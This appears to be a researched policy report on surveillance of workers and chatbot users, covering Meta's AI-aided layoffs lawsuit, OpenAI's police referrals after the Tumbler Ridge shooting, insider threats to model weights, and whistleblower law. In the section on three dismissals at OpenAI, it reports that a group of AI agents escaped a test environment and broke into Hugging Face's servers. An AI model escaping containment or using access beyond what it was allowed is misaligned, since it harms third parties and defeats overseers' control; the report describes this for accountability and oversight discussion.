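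Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead privacy regulator in the EU, that the tool's "primary purpose" did not include collecting EU employees' data or recording their screens. That statement does not rule out Meta collecting such data and training on it. Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties called it "essential" that the regulator investigate. As of June 1 it had not opened a formal investigation, according to The Next Web. The suspension three weeks later stopped the collection but did not settle whether the data Meta already had was lawful.

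### The layoffs lawsuit

Twenty-six current and former Meta employees sued the company anonymously in federal court in California on July 13. Meta had selected all of them for its May layoffs. According to CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs*, each had taken protected medical or family leave and had requested or received an accommodation for a disability.

The plaintiffs allege that Meta drew up its layoff list with a "constellation" of AI systems instead of relying on "the considered judgment of managers who knew the work", according to the complaint quoted in Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026). Wiessner, reporting for Reuters, writes that the systems they describe include an AI assistant called Metamate, a "second brain" that tracked communications and documents, and a productivity score based on keystrokes,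 screen content, emails and browser history. The plaintiffs say Meta also counted how much people used AI tools, and did not pause any of this while they were on leave.

Such a score could penalize leave. Suppose an employee is away for eight weeks of a 13-week quarter and works as much as her colleagues in the other five. She scores 38 percent of what they do if the software averages her activity over the whole quarter, but the same as they do if it averages over only the weeks she worked. The law firm Holland & Hart therefore advises employers, in *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't*, to ask what their "neutral" metrics measure.

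If Meta used keystrokes collected by MCI in the score, it broke the promise it made in April. No court has found that this happened. MCI had been running for only about a month when Meta notified staff of the layoffs on May 20, so the plaintiffs may be describing information from other tools.

Meta denies the central claim. *Wave of the Future* (Black, 2026) reports that its human resources director, Linh Doan, said in a sworn declaration that "human business leaders" had made the decisions using "documented, neutral criteria". Meta has also denied using employees' AI usage to choose whom to lay off. Human involvement would not settle much on its own, because a manager can consult a score before making the final decision. The criteria the managers used and the source of the numbers matter more.

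On July 17, Judge William Orrick refused to temporarily block the layoffs. He wrote that the plaintiffs could not show how Meta had chosen whom to lay off because "they were not in the rooms where it happened". Wiessner reports in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* that Orrick considered himself bound to accept Meta's account because the plaintiffs had no evidence to rebut it. But Orrick also said that discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, would be needed to test the credibility of Meta's witnesses.

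Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* explains that Orrick thought money could make up for most of the harm, such as lost pay, insurance and stock. He viewed the harm differently for four plaintiffs on Meta-sponsored visas, who might have to leave the country within 60 days, and ordered Meta to explain why it had selected them for termination. He also found "serious questions going to the merits" of the claims. The plaintiffs' lawyers emphasized that phrase, but it reflects a lower standard than a finding that the plaintiffs would probably win.

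At a hearing on August 24, Orrick said the plaintiffs were unlikely to get a longer-lasting injunction either. According to Miller (2026), in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, the evidence so far had not persuaded Orrick that they were likely to succeed. He thought their claims were probably better suited to arbitration, where they could ask for an independent audit of the layoff decisions. None of this is a finding on whether Meta used AI or keystroke data to choose whom to dismiss.

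An auditor could answer that question better than the judge, because an auditor could inspect the scores and see who had opened them. But the employees had agreed to arbitrate individually and confidentially. Christine Webber, a lawyer for workers who is not involved in the case, told Reuters that someone who proves in arbitration that a system discriminates has "no way of sharing that information with other employees". Even if an auditor found that keystrokes had influenced the layoffs, most of the 8,000 people who lost their jobs might never learn of it.

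## ChatGPT conversations, police referrals and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

A chatbot company receives every conversation in order to answer it, whereas an employer usually has to install software to read what its staff type. People also tell chatbots things they would never write on a work laptop. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police, and the teenager killed eight people the following February.

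### From a flag to a police referral

Software does the first screening. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company uses classifiers (programs trained to score text for signs of a violation), blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares an uploaded file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. It also uses reasoning models, so one AI system reads the messages people send to another.

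Suppose a student in Halifax is writing a story about a school shooting. Over three evenings, he asks ChatGPT how his character would hide a gun and what the character would say to his sister the night before. The software flags the third conversation, and a trained reviewer opens it. She also reads the surrounding messages and looks at his earlier activity, because she can't tell from one question about hiding a gun whether he is writing fiction. She can dismiss the flag, decide that he has broken the rules, or pass the case on for closer review. As with Ines's late login, clearing an innocent person requires reading more about him than the software flagged.

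If the reviewer finds a serious violation, OpenAI closes the account, looks for the user's other accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal. OpenAI investigates a small share of cases more deeply, rating the risk against set criteria and consulting mental health and behavioral experts on difficult ones. It notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". In 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring people who threatened only themselves, because ChatGPT conversations are so private.

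Referring a user to the police should require stronger evidence than banning them, because a mistaken referral may bring armed officers to the user's door, and no appeal can undo the disclosure. A user banned by mistake loses an account and may get it back on appeal. OpenAI's process broadly reflects this higher standard for referrals.

OpenAI also has milder options, which matter for the third step of a proportionality test. Since July 2026, parents who have linked their account to their teenager's get an alert if OpenAI closes the teenager's account over violence (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). In October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation when someone seems fixated on violence, and that repeated cases could lead to a temporary suspension. These measures may help someone who is drifting toward violence, but they will do little about someone who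 has already decided to attack and can open another account.

### The account banned in June 2025

Jesse Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, why the company had banned the account but not referred it to police. The automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers had considered both actions. They did not find "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral.

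British Columbia gives a different account in a lawsuit it filed in September. The province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*, and no court has tested it. Better criteria might prevent a repeat if reviewers misjudged the danger, but would not be enough if leaders overruled reviewers who had judged it correctly.

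On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She then killed herself. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had been using a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. When OpenAI banned her first account, she learned that it objected to what she wrote, but it did not alert anyone who could check on her.

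O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company would consider a referral. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June. That is weaker evidence for the criteria than it seems, because by then OpenAI knew what the user had done. A better test would be to have reviewers apply the criteria to a few thousand old bans, without knowing the outcomes, and count how many other users they would refer to the police.

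According to the letter, OpenAI began refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", before the shooting. If it had rechecked banned accounts as it loosened the criteria, it might have reached the shooter's account in time. In the letter, OpenAI promises to review the thresholds of its automated systems periodically, but not to re-examine old bans.

### Tarasoff and the duty to warn

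By late September, plaintiffs had filed 38 Tumbler Ridge cases against OpenAI in federal court in Northern California, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026). Families filed seven in April, and plaintiffs including teachers, students and a principal filed 30 more on September 2. The province and the local school board filed theirs on September 21. They are seeking the cost of a replacement school, mental health care and other services, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

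The claim that OpenAI should have warned the police relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. In August 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff, who was abroad for the summer. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered no further steps to detain him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her that October.

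American law does not normally require one person to protect another from a third person. The court made an exception because a therapist has a "special relationship" with a patient. If a therapist determines that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, or should have determined it by the standards of the profession, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim or calling the police. The majority wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," though it accepted that confidentiality matters in therapy.

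California later narrowed the rule. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighborhood, and he soon killed a child there. The same court held that the county had no duty to warn because the threat did not identify a victim. A 1985 statute similarly limits therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a "reasonably identifiable" victim.

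### What extending it to OpenAI would require

A court would first have to find a special relationship between OpenAI and its users or their victims. Therapists meet their patients, take a history and are trained to assess them, while OpenAI's reviewers read text from strangers. The plaintiffs can answer that OpenAI chose to have people assess users for danger and hired behavioral experts to help. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, who is hearing the cases, has noted that the chats came from someone who identified herself as a minor struggling with her mental health.

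The need for an identifiable victim is a harder problem for the plaintiffs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies having the duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens "a readily identifiable person". If Van Rootselaar's conversations in June 2025 pointed to no particular person or school, the case resembles *Thompson* more than *Tarasoff*. The plaintiffs would then need to persuade the court that warning the police is different from warning the public at large, because a company can call the police without knowing who is in danger.

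They would also have to prove causation. In *Tarasoff* the police heard about the threat, questioned Poddar and released him. Canadian police might likewise have visited Van Rootselaar, found no grounds to hold her and left. But they might instead have found weapons or persuaded her family to get help, and they would have had eight months to do so.

If British Columbia's account is right, then in this case, as in *Tarasoff*, a professional thought someone was dangerous and a superior blocked further action. Justice Stanley Mosk, who partly dissented in 1976, would have limited the duty to therapists who had actually predicted violence, excluding those who merely should have predicted it. Applied to AI companies, his version would avoid punishing them for failing to spot one conversation among billions. But it would also give them a reason to stop reviewers from recording that a user seemed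 dangerous.

Another of the province's claims creates a similar incentive. It alleges "negligent undertaking", meaning that OpenAI publicly took on detecting and referring threats and then did it carelessly. If the claim succeeds, a company that promises to screen for violence could be worse off than one that promises nothing. A legislature could avoid this by setting the same minimum standard for every company.

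The California court's critics warned in 1976 that the duty would keep dangerous patients away from therapy. A 2014 study by the economist Griffin Edwards offers some evidence for this. It compared US states that adopted such laws at different times and reported that mandatory duties to warn increased homicides by about 5 percent. The figure is uncertain because state murder rates change for many reasons, but dangerous users could similarly avoid chatbots that might report them. In its defense, OpenAI says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests over 1,800 times and suggested over 500 times that she get professional help. It also says that after a series of these responses she wrote that she would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent.

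Those numbers help OpenAI answer the claim that ChatGPT encouraged her. They help less with the claim that it failed to warn, because 1,800 refusals to one person are a good reason to review the account. How much less depends on when the refusals occurred and which of her accounts they involved.

OpenAI filed its motion to dismiss weeks before a less redacted version became public on December 7, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). It has made a similar argument in Florida over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has also asked for the Tumbler Ridge cases to go to British Columbia, where *Tarasoff* is not binding.

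### Disputes over who may see the records

Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that OpenAI gave the police Van Rootselaar's second account upon finding it, but refused to give her chat history to the provincial government. In court, OpenAI asked to keep the chats under seal, citing the police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the US Stored Communications Act.

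On December 3, Corley rejected the blanket request. Neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the press had already published many of the conversations. She allowed narrow redactions, such as removing guidance on making weapons, and postponed deciding how to handle the complete logs.

Her holding that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT could affect other users. The Act bars email providers from voluntarily giving messages to the police without an emergency or another exception. If courts eventually decide that it doesn't cover chatbot conversations, OpenAI's own policy would matter much more. That policy is to give governments user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026).

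British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating, and ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. OpenAI is entitled to argue that the regulator has asked for too much. But almost everything outsiders know about OpenAI's screening comes from the company itself, and a privacy regulator is well placed to check whether it reads too much and whether it acts sensibly on what it reads.

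### Proposals to require referrals

After the shooting, Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, said the government might tighten the law if OpenAI did not change its safety protocols. The Logic reported that the government also asked an expert panel whether AI companies should have to report imminent threats of violence. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy argued for immediately bringing chatbots under a revised online harms law.

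In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) opposed using that law to make companies report private chats. The earlier version of the bill, which died in Parliament in 2025, exempted private messages and did not generally require platforms to search for harmful content. A duty to report what people tell a chatbot in private would reverse that approach and make companies part of the state's system for policing speech.

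Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June 2026, would require AI companies to have crisis intervention protocols for users who express a desire to commit violence or harm themselves, according to Global News. The bill does not settle when a company should call the police, and Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34* criticizes it for leaving that to later regulations. The public could comment on draft regulations, and the law firm Torys (2026) notes that some issues would require consulting the Privacy Commissioner or the national police. British Columbia's attorney general at the time welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)).

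The regulations will have to address the word "imminent". Van Rootselaar attacked about eight months after OpenAI banned her, so a duty to report threats that are imminent in the ordinary sense might not have covered her in June 2025. Without that word, the duty would cover a great many people who describe violence and never commit it. "Expresses a desire to commit violence" is a reasonable trigger for showing someone a helpline, but using it as a trigger for calling the police would include anyone who types that he could kill his brother. Canada could instead send less urgent cases to a team of clinicians and police who specialize in assessing threats, though this would still give private conversations to the state.

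In the United States, British Columbia is seeking a court order that would impose stricter referral rules. Federal law already requires online providers to report one kind of content, apparent child sexual abuse material, to a national clearinghouse. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 such reports and Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, made 15,079. The law does not require providers to search for this material. If it did, courts might treat the companies as government agents and apply the Fourth Amendment to their searches.

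This law is a poor model for violent talk. Most writing about violence is lawful and somebody has to interpret it, whereas possessing an abuse image is itself a crime and software can often match the image to a known file. The law's distinction between searching and reporting is still worth copying. A law could require a company to refer a user once its own reviewers conclude that the danger is serious, without requiring it to search everyone's chats.

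### Two hundred referrals and no outcomes

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September 2026, a little over two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not disclose which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore calculate how many were well founded.

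The number is too small for OpenAI to be passing every automated flag to the police. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and referred roughly one in a million or fewer that quarter, so people or software must have filtered out nearly all the false alarms that screening on this scale produces. We don't know how many users' conversations the reviewers read to find those 200. The intrusion was modest for the purpose if they read the conversations of 2,000 users, but not if they read those of two million.

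OpenAI wrote that its referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports. One was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who was accused of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. Authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt.

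The referral may have saved the child, but that is not yet proven. Going by those dates, the man was already in custody in June, so his referral was not one of the 200. His lawyer also objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the omission is a serious defect, because investigators can't tell what a message like "yes, do that" means without seeing the question it answers.

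ChatGPT conversations may now reach the police more often through OpenAI's own referrals than through police requests. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 146 government requests for the content of conversations in the first half of 2026, 620 for other data such as account details, and 28 emergency requests. At the third-quarter rate, OpenAI would make over 400 referrals in six months. Police in the United States usually need a judge's approval to request content, but OpenAI can decide on its own to make a referral.

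Anthropic publishes more about bans but no count of referrals over violence. It banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11 percent of the number appealed. That percentage can't be applied to all bans, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal and many of the banned accounts were probably spam. Still, the overturned bans suggest that Anthropic bans thousands of accounts a month by mistake. A company could also publish how many of its referrals the police dismissed, how many led to charges and how many it later regretted. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027 but has not committed to including any of these figures.

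### What the providers keep

A company can refer only what it still has. The main providers' consumer policies differed considerably in late 2025:

| | Ordinary chats | After the user deletes them | Flagged or reviewed chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days, or longer for security or legal reasons | No fixed limit |
| Claude | Until the user deletes them; up to five years in training data, if the user allows training | Up to 30 days | Up to two years, and safety scores up to seven |
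| Gemini (Google) | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting | Removal from the account begins at once | Up to three years if a person reviewed them, even after deletion |

All three companies let people read some conversations. Google had human reviewers, including contractors, read some chats to improve its products, and told users not to enter anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Anthropic's staff could not read chats by default, but could if the user sent them as feedback or the safety team needed them to enforce the company's rules. OpenAI allowed authorized staff and contractors to read chats to investigate abuse, provide support, meet legal duties and, unless the user opted out, improve its models.

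Courts can also override storage limits. In May 2025, a US court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, and the order lasted until September. Some business customers can arrange for OpenAI not to store their conversations at all, so a reviewer can't read them later.

Storing flagged chats for longer is defensible because an investigator may need to see whether someone has returned to the same subject. Without OpenAI's records, nobody could now examine its June 2025 decision. But the student in Halifax also has his story stored for longer because the software flagged it by mistake. Deleting a chat soon after a reviewer clears it would mostly solve this problem.

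### Designs that limit reading

In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system for studying conversations in bulk. An AI model summarizes each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Clio groups similar summaries, and another model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups with too few different users, and a further model checks the descriptions for private information. An analyst can then see that many people are asking for help with job applications, for example, but not who they are or what they wrote.

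When Anthropic tested Clio on about 20,000 invented conversations whose topics it knew, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy. Clio also helped uncover a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, which was hard to detect from any single conversation. To ban those accounts, however, someone has to trace the group back to individual users, and from then on users' privacy depends on who is allowed to do that.

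Clio would probably not have found Van Rootselaar, because it is designed to hide patterns that only a few people share. It could help more in the student's case. If a large group of flagged chats turned out to be fiction, engineers could adjust the classifier without reading any of the chats.

Other designs prevent the provider from seeing conversations. In confidential computing, the user's device encrypts a message so that only a sealed area of a processor in the data center can decrypt it. The device first checks a signed statement from the processor identifying the software it is running, and sends nothing if that software is not on an approved list. The model answers inside the sealed area, which then erases the conversation. Apple announced a system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024, and publishes the software so that outsiders can inspect it. But in 2025, researchers extracted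 secret keys from several confidential-computing processors with equipment costing under $1,000. They needed physical access to the machines, which a data center's operator has.

A provider that cannot see conversations cannot refer anyone to the police or answer a police request for their content. The model can still refuse requests and suggest a helpline. A company could also run a classifier inside the sealed area and release a conversation to reviewers only when the conversation's score passed a threshold. Staff could not browse conversations, and users could check that the company was using the threshold it had published. This design would not make the classifier better at telling the student from someone planning an attack, and a government could order the company to lower the threshold. But users' devices would not accept the new software until the company published it, so the change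 would be hard to hide.

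## AI company employees: protecting models and protecting people who raise concerns

AI companies screen their customers' conversations, but their employees can do other kinds of damage. An engineer could sell a copy of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, or alter the training data so that the model misbehaves when its input contains a certain phrase. But employees are also the people most likely to notice when a company is hiding a danger, and they may have to copy confidential files, as a thief would, to prove it to a regulator.

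### A year of uploads at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centers. The US Department of Justice's original indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), describes Google's monitoring at the time. Google logged employees' file transfers, including those to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. It also compared door badge records with the network addresses from which people logged in, so that a login from one place and a badge scan in another would raise an alert.

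Between May 2022 and May 2023, Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account. He copied text into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Meanwhile, one Chinese startup offered him a job as chief technology officer, and he founded another.

On December 2, 2023, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and Google noticed this time. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and had no intention of leaving. On December 8 he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7. Google did not lock his laptop or search his network history until December 29, when it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive. The search revealed the earlier uploads. Camera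 footage showed that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge to make him appear to be in the office. The FBI carried out a search warrant the day before his flight.

Google had recorded the uploads for a year without recognizing them. Its detection system, Facade, is weak at detecting people who steal files related to their own work, and Ding's job gave him access to what he took. Software that recorded his clipboard might have caught the copying sooner, but it would have been simpler to search the existing log on December 8 for other uploads to personal accounts. That search would have been narrow, and Google had a concrete reason for it. The case supports keeping transfer logs for well over a year, since the first upload was 19 months old when Google found it, but it does little to justify logging keystrokes or reading messages.

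In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding stole more than 2,000 pages about Google's custom chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer.

Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on August 20 because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the other seven counts, though Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding's lawyers argued that the files were personal notes to help him remember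 his work, and The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent them to anyone.

On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding, a former Google engineer, to one day less than a year in prison for stealing AI trade secrets, along with two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

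### Limits on access and checks on people

Ding took designs and software specifications, not model weights. Weights are in some ways easier to protect, because the files are very large and a company can keep them in a few places. RAND (2024), an American research institute, interviewed more than 30 experts for its report on securing weights, who generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. Of the report's five security levels, Level 3 is the lowest meant to stop insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks remaining at Level 2.

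Many Level 3 measures restrict everyone, whatever their intentions. At most 20 people would be able to copy the weights, and 50 could work with them directly on an isolated network. Another 100 could run their own code on the weights, but only through a system that limits how much data comes out. Two people would have to approve changes to sensitive code.

The limit on output works because the model files are large. RAND suggests that a researcher might get a quota of one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need about 83 years to smuggle out a one-terabyte model, and 50 working together would need 20 months. RAND also warns that thieves could compress the weights or might need only part of them, and recommends assuming that the useful size is at least ten times smaller. At a tenth of the size, one researcher would need about eight years and 50 would need two months,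 so the company also has to limit the number of accounts with a quota.

Other Level 3 measures apply to people. The company would check the background of every employee and, every six months, screen those with access to weights or other sensitive systems. To deter theft, it would tell staff that it monitors their use of the weights. It would set up an insider-threat program based partly on guidance from the US government's National Insider Threat Task Force. Level 4 adds occasional "integrity testing" of employees. If these tests used fake approaches from outsiders, staff might suspect that a genuine journalist or regulator was a test too.

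Under a proportionality test, the limits on access should come first. A data quota stops a thief whom no analyst has noticed, and nobody has to judge employees' loyalty or finances. It also slows down researchers, who can't inspect a model freely. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted the number cut to a few dozen or fewer, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

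A quota does much less to protect the ideas behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), points out that someone can pass on a valuable technique in a short conversation or learn it from a glimpse of a screen. Its main remedy is compartmentalization, which means letting each person see only what their job requires. This would have limited what Ding could reach, though not what he could take from his own area. It also makes reporting concerns harder. A researcher who sees one part of a project may not realize that the whole is dangerous, and if only 15 people can open a document, the company can easily guess who took it to a regulator.

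### What the companies have promised

In October 2023, OpenAI said it was "continuing to invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for its unreleased weights, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Later commitments were more specific but left gaps. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommended roughly Level 3 on RAND's scale for models that could greatly speed up AI research, but only Level 2, which does not cover insiders, for models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons.

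Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, including by limiting data leaving its systems and requiring two people to approve access to model weights. Shortly before, it had narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered theft by "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have, or can request, lasting access to systems that process weights. This was more candid than claiming to stop everyone, but these insiders are the people best placed to steal a model.

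In its policy at the time, Anthropic also promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy. It promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticize a former employer, to discourage them from raising safety concerns in public. None of these commitments limits what a company may read when it investigates an employee.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer protects unreleased model weights from people inside and outside the company. The law lets each company choose the measures, so a company could comply through tight access limits or heavy surveillance of its staff.

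### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. OpenAI called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what information was involved.

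The dispute grew out of an incident that OpenAI revealed in July. A group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job, and said he had received no further details.

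Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The Associated Press report gives no separate explanation for Wang's dismissal.

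Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing honest safety work. OpenAI had a legitimate interest in deciding what METR saw, even though it had invited METR in. An outside investigator doesn't need customers' data, for example, and might not need the details of an unfixed security flaw. But an investigation of a company is worth little if its staff risk their jobs by answering questions too fully. To judge the dismissals, an outsider would need to know what the rules said about METR, what each researcher shared, and whether OpenAI had tolerated similar sharing by people who had not criticized it.

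ABC News does not say how OpenAI learned of the communications. OpenAI's security software could have flagged them, a colleague or METR could have mentioned them, or the researchers might never have hidden them. The case is therefore not evidence that monitoring catches leakers or that OpenAI used monitoring against critics.

The researchers also wrote that they feared the "internal and external communications" about their dismissals had chilled a culture in which people disagreed openly about safety. This is plausible whatever the reason for the dismissals. Colleagues who know only that three safety researchers lost their jobs after sharing information may decide to share less. But the letter describes only a fear, and earlier studies found that chilling effects are hard to measure. OpenAI could reduce any chilling effect by telling staff precisely which kinds of contact with evaluators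 it allows, without discussing the three researchers.

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner later said on a podcast that the alleged leak was a planning document on safety, which he had checked for sensitive material and sent to three outside researchers for comments. He also said he had earlier received a warning for sending board members a memo about the company's weak security. OpenAI disputed much of his account. In both the 2024 and 2026 disputes, the company and the researcher disagreed about what counted as sensitive, and no outsider had the authority to decide.

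### Whom the law protects

Two laws and one bill deal with employees who report AI risks. SB 53 is in force, and the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Members of the US Congress introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025.

| | SB 53 (California) | Whistleblower Directive (EU) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
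| Who is covered | Employees of developers of the largest models whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff and others who learn of a breach through work | Employees and contractors |
| Which disclosures | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's AI rules | Breaches of the AI Act | Violations of federal law involving AI, failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology |
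| To whom | California's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague in a covered role with authority to investigate | The company's reporting channel, a national authority or the EU's AI Office, and the public in limited cases | Federal regulators and law enforcement, Congress, or people inside the company with authority to act |

SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its whistleblower protections do not cover an engineer outside the safety teams who finds evidence of such a risk, although California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government. SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on what the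 company has done about their report.

The EU directive protects many more people, but they need reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken a rule. It does not cover dangers that the AI Act does not address. Whistleblowers may go public if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger, or if the authorities fail to act in time. The directive probably gives little protection to an employee in San Francisco who is fired for writing to the AI Office in Brussels, because American courts would hear any dispute over the firing.

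The US bill would fill some of these gaps. It would cover dangers that involve no illegal conduct, and it would protect a warning about poor security like the one Aschenbrenner says he gave. It would also stop employers from using employment contracts to make staff give up these rights or take such disputes to private arbitration.

None of these texts clearly protects a conversation with an outside evaluator such as METR. SB 53's list of people to whom a covered employee may report does not include nonprofits. The EU directive lets a company appoint an outside body to run its reporting channel, and that body could be an evaluator. Otherwise, a researcher who takes a concern to an evaluator may have less protection than one who takes it directly to the attorney general.

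### Telling a thief from a whistleblower

Suppose Maya, a safety tester at an AI company in San Francisco, discovers that the company's published safety report leaves out a test in which a model gave useful help with a dangerous pathogen. At ten at night she copies 40 pages of results to a personal drive, and the next day she sends them to a lawyer who is preparing a report to the attorney general. That week her colleague Leo copies the same pages for a competitor that has offered him a job.

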